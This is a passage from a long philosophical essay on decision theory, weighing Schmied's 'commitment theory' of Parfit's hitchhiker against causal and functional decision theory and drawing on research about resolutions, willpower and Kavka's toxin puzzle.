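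Suppose an act is rational whenever it comes from the disposition that does best across a person's life. Then whether it is rational to take one box in the original Newcomb problem depends on how likely the person is to meet the demon on some other occasion. Similarly, the hitchhiker's reason for paying depends on whether someone elsewhere punishes people for being the type who pays. Even if such punishers are rare, a causal decision theorist can fairly say that they are irrelevant to the hitchhiker's choice at the cash machine.

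McClennen's view suits commitment theory better than Schmied implies when he calls the payment irrational. Schmied expects resolute choice to fail in situations that people didn't foresee when they made their plans, though he says that he hasn't fully read the academic work and that readers should treat his opinion cautiously. But the great commitment is meant to cover such situations. If such a general intention counts as a plan, a resolute chooser could make the commitment in January, keep it in June and consider both rational. Schmied's proposal would then work the same way without his claim that paying is irrational.

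Resolute choice also demands willpower, and Jean-Yves Jaffray, another decision theorist, doubted that people could psychologically manage it. He modelled a person as a succession of selves who obey earlier selves only to a limited extent. Suppose the hitchhiker's later self will pay at most $5,000 out of obedience. A driver who charges $1,000 can trust them to pay, but one who charges $50,000 will leave them in the desert, even though they would gladly have agreed to the price. In this model, the value of the great commitment depends on how far the later self will obey, whether or not obeying is rational.

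### Separate verdicts on the act and the disposition

MacAskill's position, which Schmied calls Global CDT, lies between these two sides. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill borrows from moral philosophy the idea of an "evaluative focal point", which is anything a theory assesses, such as acts, motives, characters or sets of rules. A theory can assess some of these directly and others only indirectly. In Brad Hooker's version of rule consequentialism, for example, rules are good if following them has good consequences, and acts are right if they conform to those rules. An act can then be right even if another would have done more good.

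Gauthier's early view has the same structure, with dispositions in place of rules. Global CDT instead applies directly to both the disposition and the act, so MacAskill can approve of being a person who pays and still call paying irrational. Something similar happens in ethics, where some people who become convinced of utilitarianism do less good as a result, for instance because others come to see them as manipulative. By the utilitarian standard, they would have acted better had they never heard of it. Hitchhikers who become convinced of CDT are in much the same position if drivers notice.

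Schmied complains that Global CDT breaks up what ought to be a single idea. It gives people separate verdicts on their character, their rules and each act, whereas the attraction of FDT was that it came down to acting as one would have precommitted to act. This complaint is partly a matter of taste, but the separate verdicts also create a practical problem. A hitchhiker who consults Global CDT at the cash machine learns that their disposition to pay is good but that paying is wrong, and gets no help in deciding which verdict to act on.

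The philosopher Kenny Easwaran also separates the two questions. Commenting on Schmied's newsletter, he said that CDT and FDT are both right, because CDT identifies the rational act and FDT identifies the rational algorithm for making decisions. In his view, Newcomb's problem shows that the best algorithm sometimes doesn't produce the best act, though people naively expect it to. Likewise, the hitchhiker's best algorithm is one that leads him to pay, even though his best act is to leave without paying. Easwaran compared this to the old dispute in utilitarianism over whether to judge acts or rules.

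Easwaran's division would leave the two camps with nothing to disagree about, but followers of FDT don't accept it. Schmied, who agrees with them, replied that they make a much stranger claim, that the act which looks irrational is the correct one. Yudkowsky objected that Easwaran had misdescribed the theory. He said followers of FDT take the algorithm as fixed and treat its output as what they are determining, rather than imagining swapping one algorithm for another. If he is right, FDT does compete with CDT, because asking what the output should be is asking what to do. Easwaran's distinction remains useful for people who reject FDT but still want to learn from it.

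Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory has been read in two ways. Schwarz groups it with FDT and Meacham's theory, because its followers deliberately choose the acts that successful people are disposed to choose. On this reading, Fisher thinks the hitchhiker's payment can be rational. A defender of the theory on Schmied's newsletter read it as a theory of which dispositions to have, independent of what is rational. On both readings, people should look to the disposition.

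The same commenter explained Fisher's idea of a critical point. To decide whether to pay in counterfactual mugging, a person imagines an ideally rational agent who has only the information the person had at the critical point, before the coin landed, and asks which disposition that agent would adopt. The agent would adopt the one to pay, and the person can work this out even if they had never considered the problem before. This answers Schmied's worry that dispositions fail in situations nobody anticipated, as long as the critical point comes early enough.

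The commenter saw little difference between this and commitment theory. To them, a commitment seemed more like a rule that someone imposes on themselves, while a disposition is just how someone is inclined to act. A hitchhiker who always keeps promises might pay the driver without having committed to anything beyond that. Fisher's theory also allows different critical points for different decisions, which suits the way people's characters change over a lifetime. Schmied said that the psychological attachment he describes is itself a kind of disposition, but he still preferred one general commitment to many separate dispositions.

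### Who gets to keep the word "rational"

Wei Dai objected to giving up the word "rational". He thought its meaning mattered more than making updateless choice easier to accept, partly because he found it unclear what the theory advises in practice. Rationality is central to the question of what people should do. He saw no sense in conceding that people should force their future selves to be irrational before anyone had ruled out a more elegant account, on which people should be rational at all times.

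Wei Dai also asked whether Schmied's alternative view, that rationality has two facets, had any merit besides being easier to accept. Schmied pointed out that people already classify decision theories along two dimensions, as causal or evidential and as updateful or updateless.

That comparison supports him less than he suggests. A decision theory takes one position on each dimension, and the two positions together give one recommendation. Schmied's hitchhiker gets two conflicting recommendations, to leave because it is rational and to pay because it is correct.

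Schmied therefore needs to say what the hitchhiker should do when the facets conflict. If they should pay, all things considered, Wei Dai can reasonably ask why that isn't what "rational" means. If there is no all-things-considered answer, a hitchhiker who leaves without paying has been disloyal to their past self but hasn't made an overall mistake. Schmied could accept this, because his proposal requires only that the hitchhiker will pay, and the driver doesn't care what they call it. But then the proposal gives no reason for a hitchhiker to pay if they feel no loyalty to their past self at the cash machine.

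## Resolving to get up early: how ordinary self-binding works

Whether the hitchhiker feels any loyalty at the cash machine depends on how much a decision made in January can still influence them in June. Schmied sees nothing mysterious in this influence. He points out that when people tell themselves in the evening to get up early, this makes them get up even if they don't feel like it in the morning. Brains are physical systems, so thinking can change a brain's later state.

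He mentions the example in passing and gives no evidence for it. He also conflates waking at the right time with getting out of bed when one would rather stay there.

### Waking and getting up

People do seem able to prepare themselves to wake. Born and colleagues (1999), in *Timing the End of Nocturnal Sleep*, measured hormones in 15 sleeping volunteers over three nights. The volunteers expected the experimenters to wake them at 6 a.m. on one night and at 9 a.m. on another. On the remaining night they expected to sleep until 9, but the experimenters woke them at 6. When they expected to wake at 6, their blood levels of adrenocorticotropin, a hormone that helps ready the body for stress, rose markedly in the hour beforehand. The levels did not rise this way before the surprise waking.

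So someone's belief at bedtime can affect their body hours later, while they are asleep. This supports Schmied's general point about brains. But the volunteers had only been told a time, and the experimenters woke them. A sleeping person also has no wish to stay in bed for a resolution to overcome.

William James described the harder part, acting on the resolution, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). On a freezing morning, in a room without a fire, a person may lie in bed for an hour, unable to face getting up. They think how late they will be and tell themselves that staying in bed is shameful. But "the warm couch feels too delicious, the cold outside too cruel", and their resolution fades each time they are about to get up.

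James then asks how anyone ever gets up. Judging by his own experience, he thinks it usually happens without a struggle or even a decision: "We suddenly find that we have got up." The person forgets the warmth and the cold and starts daydreaming about the day ahead. Then the thought that they must not lie there any longer comes when nothing opposes it, and they get up.

If James is right, telling oneself to get up is often not enough. The person in his example spends an hour telling themselves to get up, and gets up only after they stop comparing the bed with the cold room.

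### Alarms and deposits

Many people don't trust a resolution to get them up. Suppose that when the alarm rings at 7 a.m., another hour in bed feels worth $10 to a sleeper, and getting up feels worth less. The night before, they could have put the clock across the room so they had to stand up to silence it, or given a friend $20 to keep if they were still in bed at 7:15. With the $20 at stake, a sleeper who cares only about future consequences will get up, whatever they think of last night's decision.

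Kibotzer, a service for people trying to lose weight, used a similar method. Its makers explain in *How a pathological procrastinor can lose weight* that it turned a long-term goal into guidance for each day and added a wager to enforce it. They admit that what someone does in one day makes almost no difference to their weight next year. The wager gives the person a reason to care about that day.

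A bare resolution doesn't move the clock or put money at risk. The hitchhiker has to rely on one, because nobody in the desert can hold a deposit. If bare resolutions work, something in the person must motivate them to follow through, as the $20 does for the sleeper.

### Refusing to reopen the question

The philosopher Richard Holton thinks people keep resolutions mainly by not reconsidering them. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), he defines a resolution as an intention meant to withstand contrary desires the person expects to have. Someone who resolved to work all evening but goes out because of a temptation they foresaw is weak-willed, while someone who planned to eat at one restaurant and then prefers another is at worst fickle.

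Holton distinguishes reconsidering a resolution from rehearsing it. People rehearse a resolution when they remind themselves of it, and perhaps of their reasons for it, while leaving it in force. They reconsider it when they suspend it and ask again what to do. Reconsidering is dangerous when temptation is close, because temptation can distort their judgement. Holton compares it to removing the bolts from a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water. A sleeper who thinks "I said I would get up at seven" is rehearsing. One who asks whether it really needs to be seven has started to reconsider, and will probably stay in bed.

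Some of Holton's evidence comes from Walter Mischel's experiments with young children. A child could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait for an adult to return and get two. Children who could see either reward found it much harder to wait. The children who did well covered their eyes, sang or invented games, and one took a nap. Holton suggests that seeing the cookies made the children reconsider. James's account of getting up also fits this pattern, but his sleeper makes no effort. Holton thinks refusing to reconsider usually takes some.

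Holton attributes the effort to a separate capacity, willpower, which tires like a muscle. In one experiment he cites, people who had to eat radishes instead of the chocolates in front of them later gave up sooner on a set of puzzles. This kind of evidence has weakened since he wrote. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) coordinated a replication that used a different pair of tasks with more than 2,000 participants in 23 laboratories, and found an average effect close to zero. Holton had already warned that such experiments don't show that willpower works by blocking reconsideration, so that part of his account doesn't depend on them.

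Holton (2009) describes a resolution as a pair of intentions. Someone who resolves to get up at seven intends to get up then and also intends not to reconsider. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, argues that the second intention is as open to temptation as the first.

Her argument relies on the principle that if someone seems to have a reason to do something, and there is only one rational way to do it, they will seem to have an equally strong reason to take that way. Applied to a sleeper, it goes like this:

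1. The warm bed makes it seem that there is a reason to stay in it.
2. To stay there on purpose, the sleeper has to intend to, so there seems to be a reason to form that intention.
3. Nobody can rationally intend both to stay in bed and to get up, so there seems to be a reason to drop the intention to get up.
4. Dropping it rationally requires reconsidering it first.
5. Reconsidering it while intending not to would be irrational, so there seems to be a reason to drop the intention not to reconsider.
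6. Dropping that intention rationally requires reconsidering it as well.

A sleeper who wants to stay in bed is therefore equally tempted to give up both intentions. A third intention to protect the second wouldn't help, because the same reasoning would apply to it.

Liberman concludes that a second intention can't reliably protect the first, not that resolutions always fail. Her argument damages Holton's later account of what a resolution is more than it damages his advice. It traces the steps a person would have to take to give in while still making sense of their own behaviour, and a child who covers their eyes may never reach step 1.

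Liberman proposes that someone who resolves to get up intends to get up and also *wants* not to reconsider. Someone who starts reconsidering would have to give up an intention not to, but they can keep the desire, because it isn't irrational to act against a desire. People file their taxes, for example, while wishing they didn't have to. The sleeper can therefore start to wonder about staying in bed and still want to be someone who carries out their plans, and this desire may get them up. On this view, some resolutions are stronger than others because people care more about keeping them.

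### Treating today as a test case

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains resolutions by the way people value rewards at different distances in time. In experiments, the value people give to a delayed reward roughly follows a hyperbola:

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

Here *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay, and *k* measures how impatient the person is. *Choice bundling, unpacked* (Stein and Madden, 2021) gives the example of someone with a *k* of 0.003 per day who can have $500 now or $1,000 in a year. The $1,000 is worth $1,000 / (1 + 0.003 × 365), or about $477, so they take the $500.

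The same formula gives a different answer a year earlier. The $500 is then a year away and worth $239, while the $1,000 is two years away and worth $313. So the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind when the smaller one can be had right away. The same reversal happens overnight to someone who resolves to get up early. At 11 p.m., a warm bed in the morning and the benefits of an early start are both in the future, and the early start looks better. By 7 a.m. the bed is immediately available, and staying in it looks better.

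Ainslie's remedy is to make a whole series of choices at once, which psychologists call bundling. Suppose the person must choose between three yearly payments of $500 starting today and three yearly payments of $1,000 starting in a year.

| When and how the person chooses | Value of the $500 option | Value of the $1,000 option |
|---|---|---|
| One choice, a year ahead | $239 | $313 |
| One choice, at the last moment | $500 | $477 |
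| Three choices together, at the last moment | $895 | $1,024 |

Bundling reverses the choice because the smaller payment has an advantage only when it is immediate. In the second and third pairs, both payments are still some way off, so the larger one is worth more. Bundling would make no difference to someone whose valuations fell by the same percentage for each year of delay. If they preferred the $500 at the last moment, they would also have preferred it a year earlier.

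In Ainslie's account, the sleeper decides about all their mornings together, without being forced to, by treating today as a test case. If they stay in bed this morning, they can expect to do so on other mornings like it, so giving in seems to mean losing all the early starts they had hoped for.

Holton points out that this depends on two beliefs. In his example, a smoker trying to quit must believe that resisting this cigarette will lead to quitting for good, and that smoking it means never quitting. Both beliefs are doubtful, because resisting often gets harder over the first few weeks, and many people succeed only after several failed attempts. He also thinks the account gets the experience wrong, because keeping a resolution feels like a struggle rather than simply acting on the stronger of two desires. But he accepts that people who hold the two beliefs will be more motivated to persist.

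Researchers disagree about how much effort resolve takes. Ainslie thinks that suppressing an urge always takes effort but that resolve need not. *Resolve is always effortful* (2021) replies that the supposedly effortless cases are habits formed through earlier effort. Holton similarly thinks that people who force themselves up at six every day to run eventually get dressed and go outside without thinking about it, and no longer need willpower.

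Kirby and Guastello tested bundling in 2001 by having students choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, for five weeks in a row. The first experiment used money and had 72 students, and the second used pizza and had 38. Sometimes the students made each choice separately, sometimes the experimenters suggested that the current choice was a good guide to later ones, and sometimes a single choice settled the whole series.

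In both experiments, students were more patient when one choice settled the series. The suggestion had a smaller effect with pizza. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a 2019 review, gives conflicting accounts of whether it had any effect with money. The review also covers an experiment by Hofmeyr and colleagues with 30 smokers and 30 nonsmokers, in which the suggestion had no effect on either group and forced bundling made only the smokers more patient.

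Stein and Madden ruled out the possibility that bundled rewards are attractive simply because they add up to more money. They asked 252 people online about hypothetical payments of $500 or $1,000, made in one sum or split into three or nine instalments. People were willing to wait longer for the larger total when it came in instalments, and longest when there were nine. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* reports that, among cigarette smokers, bundling had a stronger effect on losses than on gains. This may hold more generally, so someone trying to get up early might do better to picture a month of arriving late than a month of productive mornings.

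These experiments support Ainslie's arithmetic better than his account of willpower. An experimenter who lets one choice settle five weeks of rewards is providing an external device, much like the friend who holds the $20. Only the suggestion resembles what someone trying to get up early can do alone, and it had little or no effect.

### How long resolutions last

New Year's resolutions give some idea of how well people do outside the laboratory. Norcross and Vangarelli (1988), in *The Resolution Solution*, followed 200 people who had made them. After a week, 77% were still keeping their resolution, compared with 55% after a month, 40% after six months and 19% after two years. Oscarsson, Carlbring and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,066 people in Sweden and found a higher success rate, with 55% of those who answered a year later considering themselves successful.

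Without a comparison group, these figures don't show how much the resolutions helped. *Auld Lang Syne* (Norcross, Mrykalo and Blagys, 2002) compared 159 people who made a resolution with 123 who wanted to make a similar change later. After six months, 46% of the first group reported success, against 4% of the second. But people who are ready to change are probably more likely to make a resolution, and they might have done better than the second group even without one. All three studies also relied on what people said about themselves.

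The hitchhiker's task is easier than keeping a daily resolution in one respect, since they need to pay only once. Someone who resists a daily temptation 99% of the time has about a 16% chance of getting through six months without a lapse. So people can be very reliable on any given day even if few of their resolutions last.

The evidence is stronger for if-then plans, which name a situation and a response to it, such as "if the alarm rings, I will put both feet on the floor". Many of the studies randomly assign people either to make such a plan or only to have the goal. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests and found an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations. *The When and How of Planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024) combined 642 tests and found average benefits of between 0.27 and 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome. With benefits of that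 size, roughly 61% to 75% of people with a plan do better than the average person without one. The plans worked better when people were highly motivated, put them in explicit if-then form and rehearsed them.

This supports Schmied's claim that people can bind themselves by thinking. But if-then plans are thought to work because the person has linked a particular cue to a particular act, so that the cue brings the act to mind. The great commitment specifies no cue or act. Someone who expected to meet the driver could plan to pay on reaching a cash machine, but they would then hardly need the great commitment.

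A compromise would be to plan for a type of situation: "if I notice that someone acted on a forecast of my choice, I will ask what I would have committed to." This cue helps the person remember to ask the question, but the hard part at the cash machine will be acting on the answer.

### Losing weight with timeless decision theory

In *How I lost 100 pounds using TDT* (2011), Zvi Mowshowitz reports using ideas like Schmied's against an everyday temptation. He used to stop for garlic knots at a pizza place on his walk home from class. One day he thought about how he would feel if he had never bought them. He decided that feeling the full benefit today would be well worth giving them up, so he walked past, and he says he never stopped there for a snack again.

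He then set rules for other meals, went from three meals a day to two, and weighed himself daily. To keep to the rules, he reminded himself that whatever he chose now, he would choose again whenever the same situation came up. He later recognised this as timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. Critics ask where anyone would find another agent who reasons the way they do. Mowshowitz answers that a person's own past and future selves reason that way.

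Commenters noticed the resemblance to Ainslie, and several doubted that the decision theory had contributed anything. One thought Mowshowitz had just needed something to convince himself with. Another said it was enough to notice that he was following a strategy of eating too much every day. A third found that telling themselves tonight's choice would be every night's choice "worked like a charm" for flossing. But another had tried similar thoughts and wasn't cured, and pointed out that no two days are quite the same. For example, people sometimes skip junk food today because they have eaten it all week.

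Mowshowitz warns that most diets like his fail. He credits his success partly to unusually strong willpower, a liking for rules, and circumstances in which he could tolerate hunger. So the method can accompany a large change, but his story is weak evidence of how often it would produce one.

A reader of Schmied's essay brought up the post as a practical use of commitment theory. Schmied replied that coordinating with similar agents needs only the right way of comparing acts, which ordinary EDT provides, and that commitment theory is for dealing with one's own past and future selves. The garlic knots don't seem to need commitment theory. Outside the pizza place, Mowshowitz had to see his choice as part of a pattern, but he could consider everything he had learned and still conclude that it was better to walk past. Each skipped snack brought him a little closer to something he wanted, and if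 skipping it also made him more likely to skip the next, a causal decision theorist could approve.

### From the bed to the cash machine

The sleeper's preference changes only briefly. When they set the alarm, they want to get up early. When it rings, they want to stay in bed, and by noon they are usually glad that they got up. Two of these three judgements favour the resolution, and the sleeper makes the one against it while half-awake in a warm bed.

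The hitchhiker's preference changes once. In the desert they want to be someone who will pay, but in the city they would rather keep the money, even after a night's sleep. A year later they may be glad to be the kind of person who pays, since it saved their life. But considering only the moment at the cash machine, they can still say they would have been $1,000 better off walking away. A blackmail victim who refused after a mistaken threat has even less reason to be glad.

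Michael Bratman, whose theory of intention Holton builds on, puts great weight on this difference. He thinks it can be rational to stick to a plan despite temptation if one will be glad afterwards to have done so and would regret having given in. The sleeper and the smoker pass this test, but someone who has already had the whole benefit of their plan and has only its burden left does not.

The sleeper has also learned nothing important overnight. They already knew that the bed would be warm and that they would want to stay in it. The hitchhiker has learned that the rescue has happened, so paying can no longer help to bring it about. Holton and Liberman both allow people to drop a resolution when they learn something that defeats its point, and neither would call this weakness of will. Schmied could answer that the hitchhiker committed to paying once rescued, so the rescue is part of the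 plan and doesn't upset it. This is a good answer for the hitchhiker, but the sleeper's case is still different because the sleeper has something to gain by getting up.

Holton discusses a closer parallel, Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. Someone offers a person an enormous sum if they form the intention to drink a toxin that will make them ill for a day. A reliable brain scanner checks for the intention, and the person gets the money before it is time to drink. Like the driver, the scanner responds to what the person is going to do, and they already have their reward by the time they have to do it.

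He finds this case harder than ordinary temptation. He thinks that once the person reopens the question, the rational course is not to drink. Whether they should reopen it is less clear. They have a reason to do so because they already have the money, so their intention has served its purpose. But the resolution was supposed to withstand exactly this wish to avoid being ill, which counts against reopening the question.

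Holton would settle such conflicts by asking which habits are beneficial in general. A habit of never reconsidering resolutions that have become pointless would do people little good in ordinary life, where toxin puzzles don't occur. He imagines a world in which a perverse god gives the necessities of life only to people who intend to suffer pointlessly afterwards. Parents there would teach their children not to reconsider, and he thinks the habit would be perfectly rational. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou counts arguments from non-reconsideration among the main attempts to show that a rational person can be resolute.

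People get some of this training in ordinary life. One person does another a favour on the understanding that they will return it, and the second person already has what they wanted when their turn comes. Holton thinks people should develop a tendency not to reconsider in such cases and let others see that they have it. Parfit's hitchhiker is a case like this with very high stakes. Most passengers pay a taxi driver at the end of a ride without weighing it up, much as James got out of bed. Hardly anyone gets comparable practice at refusing blackmailers who forecast their choices, or at paying Omega after losing a coin toss.

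The great commitment also requires people to think just when thinking is likely to weaken their resolve. Holton says that non-reconsideration has to come from ingrained habit, because a person who is deciding whether to reconsider is already reconsidering. Schmied's hitchhiker stops to ask what they would have precommitted to. This is not quite reconsideration, since they are applying the great commitment, not suspending it. But in a case like counterfactual mugging, they can't find the answer without going through the payoffs, including the fact that paying now will gain them nothing. Like the children who had to wait with the cookies in view, they have the temptation in front of them as they try to resist it.

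In *Thought Experiments on Will*, Ainslie (2007) uses both Kavka's puzzle and Newcomb's problem to explore how the will works, but his account applies to the hitchhiker only if they expect to face more choices like this one. They might then treat paying as a test case, thinking that if they break this commitment they won't be able to trust themselves with others. If they expect that loss of trust to lose them $1,500 worth of future benefits, they should pay the $1,000, but for an ordinary causal reason. If they expect to lose only $500 worth, or never to face such a choice again, the account gives them no reason to pay.

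Liberman's account carries over best, because a wish to be someone who follows through on their plans doesn't depend on the temptation being brief and needn't disappear when the person fully considers the downsides. Such a wish is also close to the psychological attachment to acting correctly that Schmied describes forming. But Liberman adds that people can't create a desire at will, and that someone who doesn't care whether an intention lasts can't turn it into a resolution. If the great commitment works the same way, a reader who counts to three with Schmied will have made it only if they already care about keeping it.

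## How an attachment to past commitments forms and moves a choice

The toxin puzzle suggests that a reader who wants to care about keeping the great commitment can't easily start caring just because it would benefit them. In Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), an eccentric billionaire offers someone $1 million if a brain scanner finds, at midnight, that they intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The money will reach their account by 10 a.m., and they are free to change their mind once they have it.

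At first they plan to form the intention, collect the million and skip the toxin, which looks easy. But someone who plans to skip the toxin doesn't intend to drink it. So they consider actually drinking it, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. Then they notice that drinking can't earn them anything, because whether they get the money will already be settled by the afternoon. So they go back to planning to skip it.

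The billionaire's contract forbids the person from creating outside incentives to drink, such as promising someone who would hold them to it, or agreeing to give everything they own to a political party they dislike if they don't drink. It also forbids hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. As midnight approaches, the person grits their teeth and mutters, "I will drink that toxin."

Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they want, just as they can't believe whatever they want. Their reasons for acting limit their intentions, as evidence limits their beliefs. The person has an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it.

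A hitchhiker in the desert who feels no loyalty to their past self wants to intend to pay, but foresees having no reason to pay once they are in the city. They can easily tell the driver that they will pay. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, points out that people can plainly make insincere commitments to others, but it is hard to see how anyone could make one to themselves. The driver in Parfit's case can tell whether the hitchhiker is sincere, so the hitchhiker must actually intend to pay.

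### What would move the person to drink

Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, describes a man, Ted, who can win the million. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks any non-fatal toxin near him unless Ted is going to drink it on purpose. Ted loses an intention only by deliberately abandoning it, and he would do that only for a reason. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that he will end up drinking the toxin anyway, so he might as well intend to and get paid. Tomorrow he will have no reason to drink it, but he will also have no reason to abandon the intention, since that wouldn't spare him the illness. He decides to stir the toxin into a milkshake just after noon.

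If Ted is possible, people can intend to do something without having any justification for doing it. Mele thinks other people fail to form the intention because they are convinced that they won't drink. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (Rudy-Hiller 2019) argues that this conviction comes from believing that they will have no *motivating* reason to drink, and that people can't intend to do something if they believe this about it. A motivating reason is one that moves someone to act and so explains why they did, but it needn't justify the act. Weak-willed people have motives for things they know they shouldn't do, and some people do things out of wilfulness, just because they said they would. Ted's motive is that he has formed the intention and has no reason to drop it.

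This principle suits commitment theory because Schmied's hitchhiker thinks that paying is irrational. They can still intend to pay without believing that loyalty justifies paying, as long as they can imagine standing at the cash machine and see what would move them to pay.

Kavka says in an aside that a promise to oneself could help one of those "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises. Suppose someone has been like this since childhood. When the billionaire arrives, they promise themselves to drink the toxin. They know they would be ashamed to back out, so they expect to drink it, and by midnight they intend to. They collect the million, drink the toxin, and are ill for a day. Rudy-Hiller likewise sets aside people who value steadfastness for its own sake, since they do have a reason to drink. Commitment theory is meant to produce people like this.

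The attachment has to exist before the promise. *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) considers whether a resolute promise to oneself, made on the spot, could create the missing reason to drink without any outside incentive. It could for someone who takes pride in keeping promises to themselves, but someone who regularly breaks them will expect to break this one too, and that expectation stops them from intending to drink.

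The great commitment resembles the billionaire's offer in that it benefits people mainly through how others respond to those who have made it, and carrying it out can be a pure loss. So a person who counts to three with Schmied while foreseeing that nothing would move them to pay has not made the commitment, however much they wish they had.

People can sometimes form an intention because they benefit from having it. Rudy-Hiller gives the example of someone who settles a future choice now so that they can stop thinking about it and get on with something important. They can do this because they will have some motive for the option they picked when the time comes. People will also have some motive to do much of what the great commitment requires. A hitchhiker who feels grateful to the driver already has some motive to pay, and the commitment only has to strengthen it. Someone who has lost the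 coin toss in counterfactual mugging owes Omega no gratitude, so their only motive for handing over $100 would be their attachment to the commitment.

### Can one realisation be enough?

A commenter on Schmied's newsletter thought making the great commitment might be possible but was "not as easy as flipping a switch", and doubted it was worth the effort, since people seem to function fine without it. Schmied replied that it might be that easy, because it comes from a moment of understanding. A commenter on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* was more sceptical, and wrote that such a precommitment, if possible at all, would not arise just from reading the phrase.

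Sudden realisations sometimes change what people do. Mowshowitz's thought about garlic knots seems to have done so, but it concerned something he already wanted. The hitchhiker's realisation has to produce a lasting motive, strong enough to make them act against what they want at the cash machine.

In *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, Sun retells Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a gambler who, afraid of ruin and of disappointing his family, sincerely resolves to quit. At that moment, he sees his whole situation as forbidding him to play. The next day, at the gaming table, the resolution melts away. He still remembers what he understood, but it is now only "a memory of an idea, a memory of a feeling", and he sits down to play.

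People are also bad at telling in advance whether a resolution will last. *Unbreakable Resolutions as an Effective Tactic for Self-Control* (Powell, Schmaltz and Radke, 2021) cites a study by Richard Wiseman of more than 3,000 people who made New Year's resolutions. At the start, 52% were confident of success, but only 12% had kept their resolution after a year. So a person's confidence that they have just made the great commitment is weak evidence that they have.

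Schmied's position is more plausible if the realisation redirects an attachment people already have. When a commenter wondered why evolution had given people such strong causal intuitions, he answered that ideas like integrity and honour have "an FDT flavor". Someone brought up to hate breaking their word may have taken years to develop that aversion, but they could still realise in a moment that walking away from the cash machine would break their word to themselves. A reader who has never minded letting themselves down might understand the essay equally well without becoming any more likely to pay.

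### Letting oneself off

Even a sincere promise to oneself seems easy to escape. If someone promises to drive a friend to the airport, only the friend can release them from the promise. But someone who makes a promise to themselves is also the one who receives it, so it seems they can release themselves whenever they like. Thomas Hobbes concluded in *Leviathan* that someone bound only to himself is not bound. At the cash machine, the hitchhiker could say "I let myself off" and keep the $1,000 without breaking any promise.

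One reply is that having the power to release oneself is different from using it. This is correct, just as a borrower owes money until the lender forgives the debt, even though the lender could do so at any time. But it won't reassure the driver, since the hitchhiker can use the power in a second and gains $1,000 by doing so. The driver needs someone who won't use it, such as Kavka's proud promise-keeper, even if that person accepts that they could.

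An attachment to a past commitment has to hold even when the person has a good reason to abandon the commitment. In Mele's example, Ted's sister Wilma keeps each intention until she either carries it out or deliberately gives it up. If she somehow came to intend to drink the toxin, she would have an excellent reason to give up that intention the next day, because doing so would spare her the illness. The hitchhiker would likewise save $1,000 by abandoning the commitment.

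Another reply is that the past self received the promise, so only the past self could cancel it. The hitchhiker can't consult the person they were in January, just as a friend who has died can't release anyone from a promise. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, thinks it borders on nonsense to say that anyone has a moral obligation to keep a promise to their past self, especially once the past self's reasons for making it have been satisfied. The toxin drinker's past self wanted the million, which has already been paid. Levy also observes that people break promises to themselves more readily than promises to others, and that the guilt feels different.

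Levy allows that the drinker has a practical reason to follow through, because the resolution was in their overall interest. But avoiding a day of pain is also in their interest, and drinking no longer brings them anything, so the reason to refuse is stronger. The same reasoning implies that the hitchhiker should keep the $1,000. This is a good argument against people who keep promises to themselves only to get more of what they want, but it has less force against someone who cares about keeping them for its own sake. The loyalty Schmied describes also doesn't depend on a moral obligation.

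Sun gives resolutions more authority, arguing that they create reasons much as promises do. A promise of a lift lets the traveller plan the day. Similarly, someone who resolves to watch only one episode of a television series can count on writing afterwards, and if they keep watching, they have raised that expectation carelessly. Changed circumstances can cancel a resolution, as a cancelled flight cancels the promise of a lift. But as a rule of thumb, Sun suggests that people shouldn't reconsider a resolution because of the thing they made it to guard against. The great commitment guards against the hitchhiker's reluctance to pay after being rescued, so by this rule that reluctance is no reason to reconsider the commitment.

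Philosophers who reject this view worry about bootstrapping. If resolving to do something created a reason to do it, people could apparently make any foolish act rational by resolving to do it. Sun replies that resolutions create strong reasons only when they express where a person really stands. Someone who resolves to do what they already have most reason not to do gets a new reason too weak to outweigh the others. A causal decision theorist could say that the hitchhiker's resolution to pay the driver is such a case. The hitchhiker's best answer is that the payment follows from a general policy they adopted in January, with good reason, and still stand by, rather than from a resolution about this payment alone. Someone who resolves at five minutes to midnight to drink the toxin, only for the money, can't give that answer.

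If resolutions are like promises, though, people should be able to release themselves from resolutions too. Hinchman's account of commitment suggests why they may have a reason not to. Christine Korsgaard holds that to form an intention, a person must identify with a principle that they expect will still guide them when they act. Hinchman disagrees. He thinks that people who commit themselves aim to satisfy a still later self, who will look back on how the acting self treated the self who made the commitment. This later self might accept "I let myself off because the promise was a mistake" but not "I let myself off because I wanted the $1,000". A hitchhiker who cares about that judgement therefore has a reason not to release themselves, unless they expect to look back with satisfaction on the money they saved.

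These replies leave the hitchhiker able to release themselves from the commitment. The attachment therefore helps the driver only if it makes the hitchhiker unwilling to do so merely because keeping the commitment has become expensive.

### "I never meant that"

Schmied assures people that they can decide they never meant anything crazy, which gives the hitchhiker another way out of the commitment. This is easier on the conscience than release, because releasing oneself means admitting that one had committed to the act. Someone who decides they never meant it sees nothing to be released from, and so nothing to feel guilty about.

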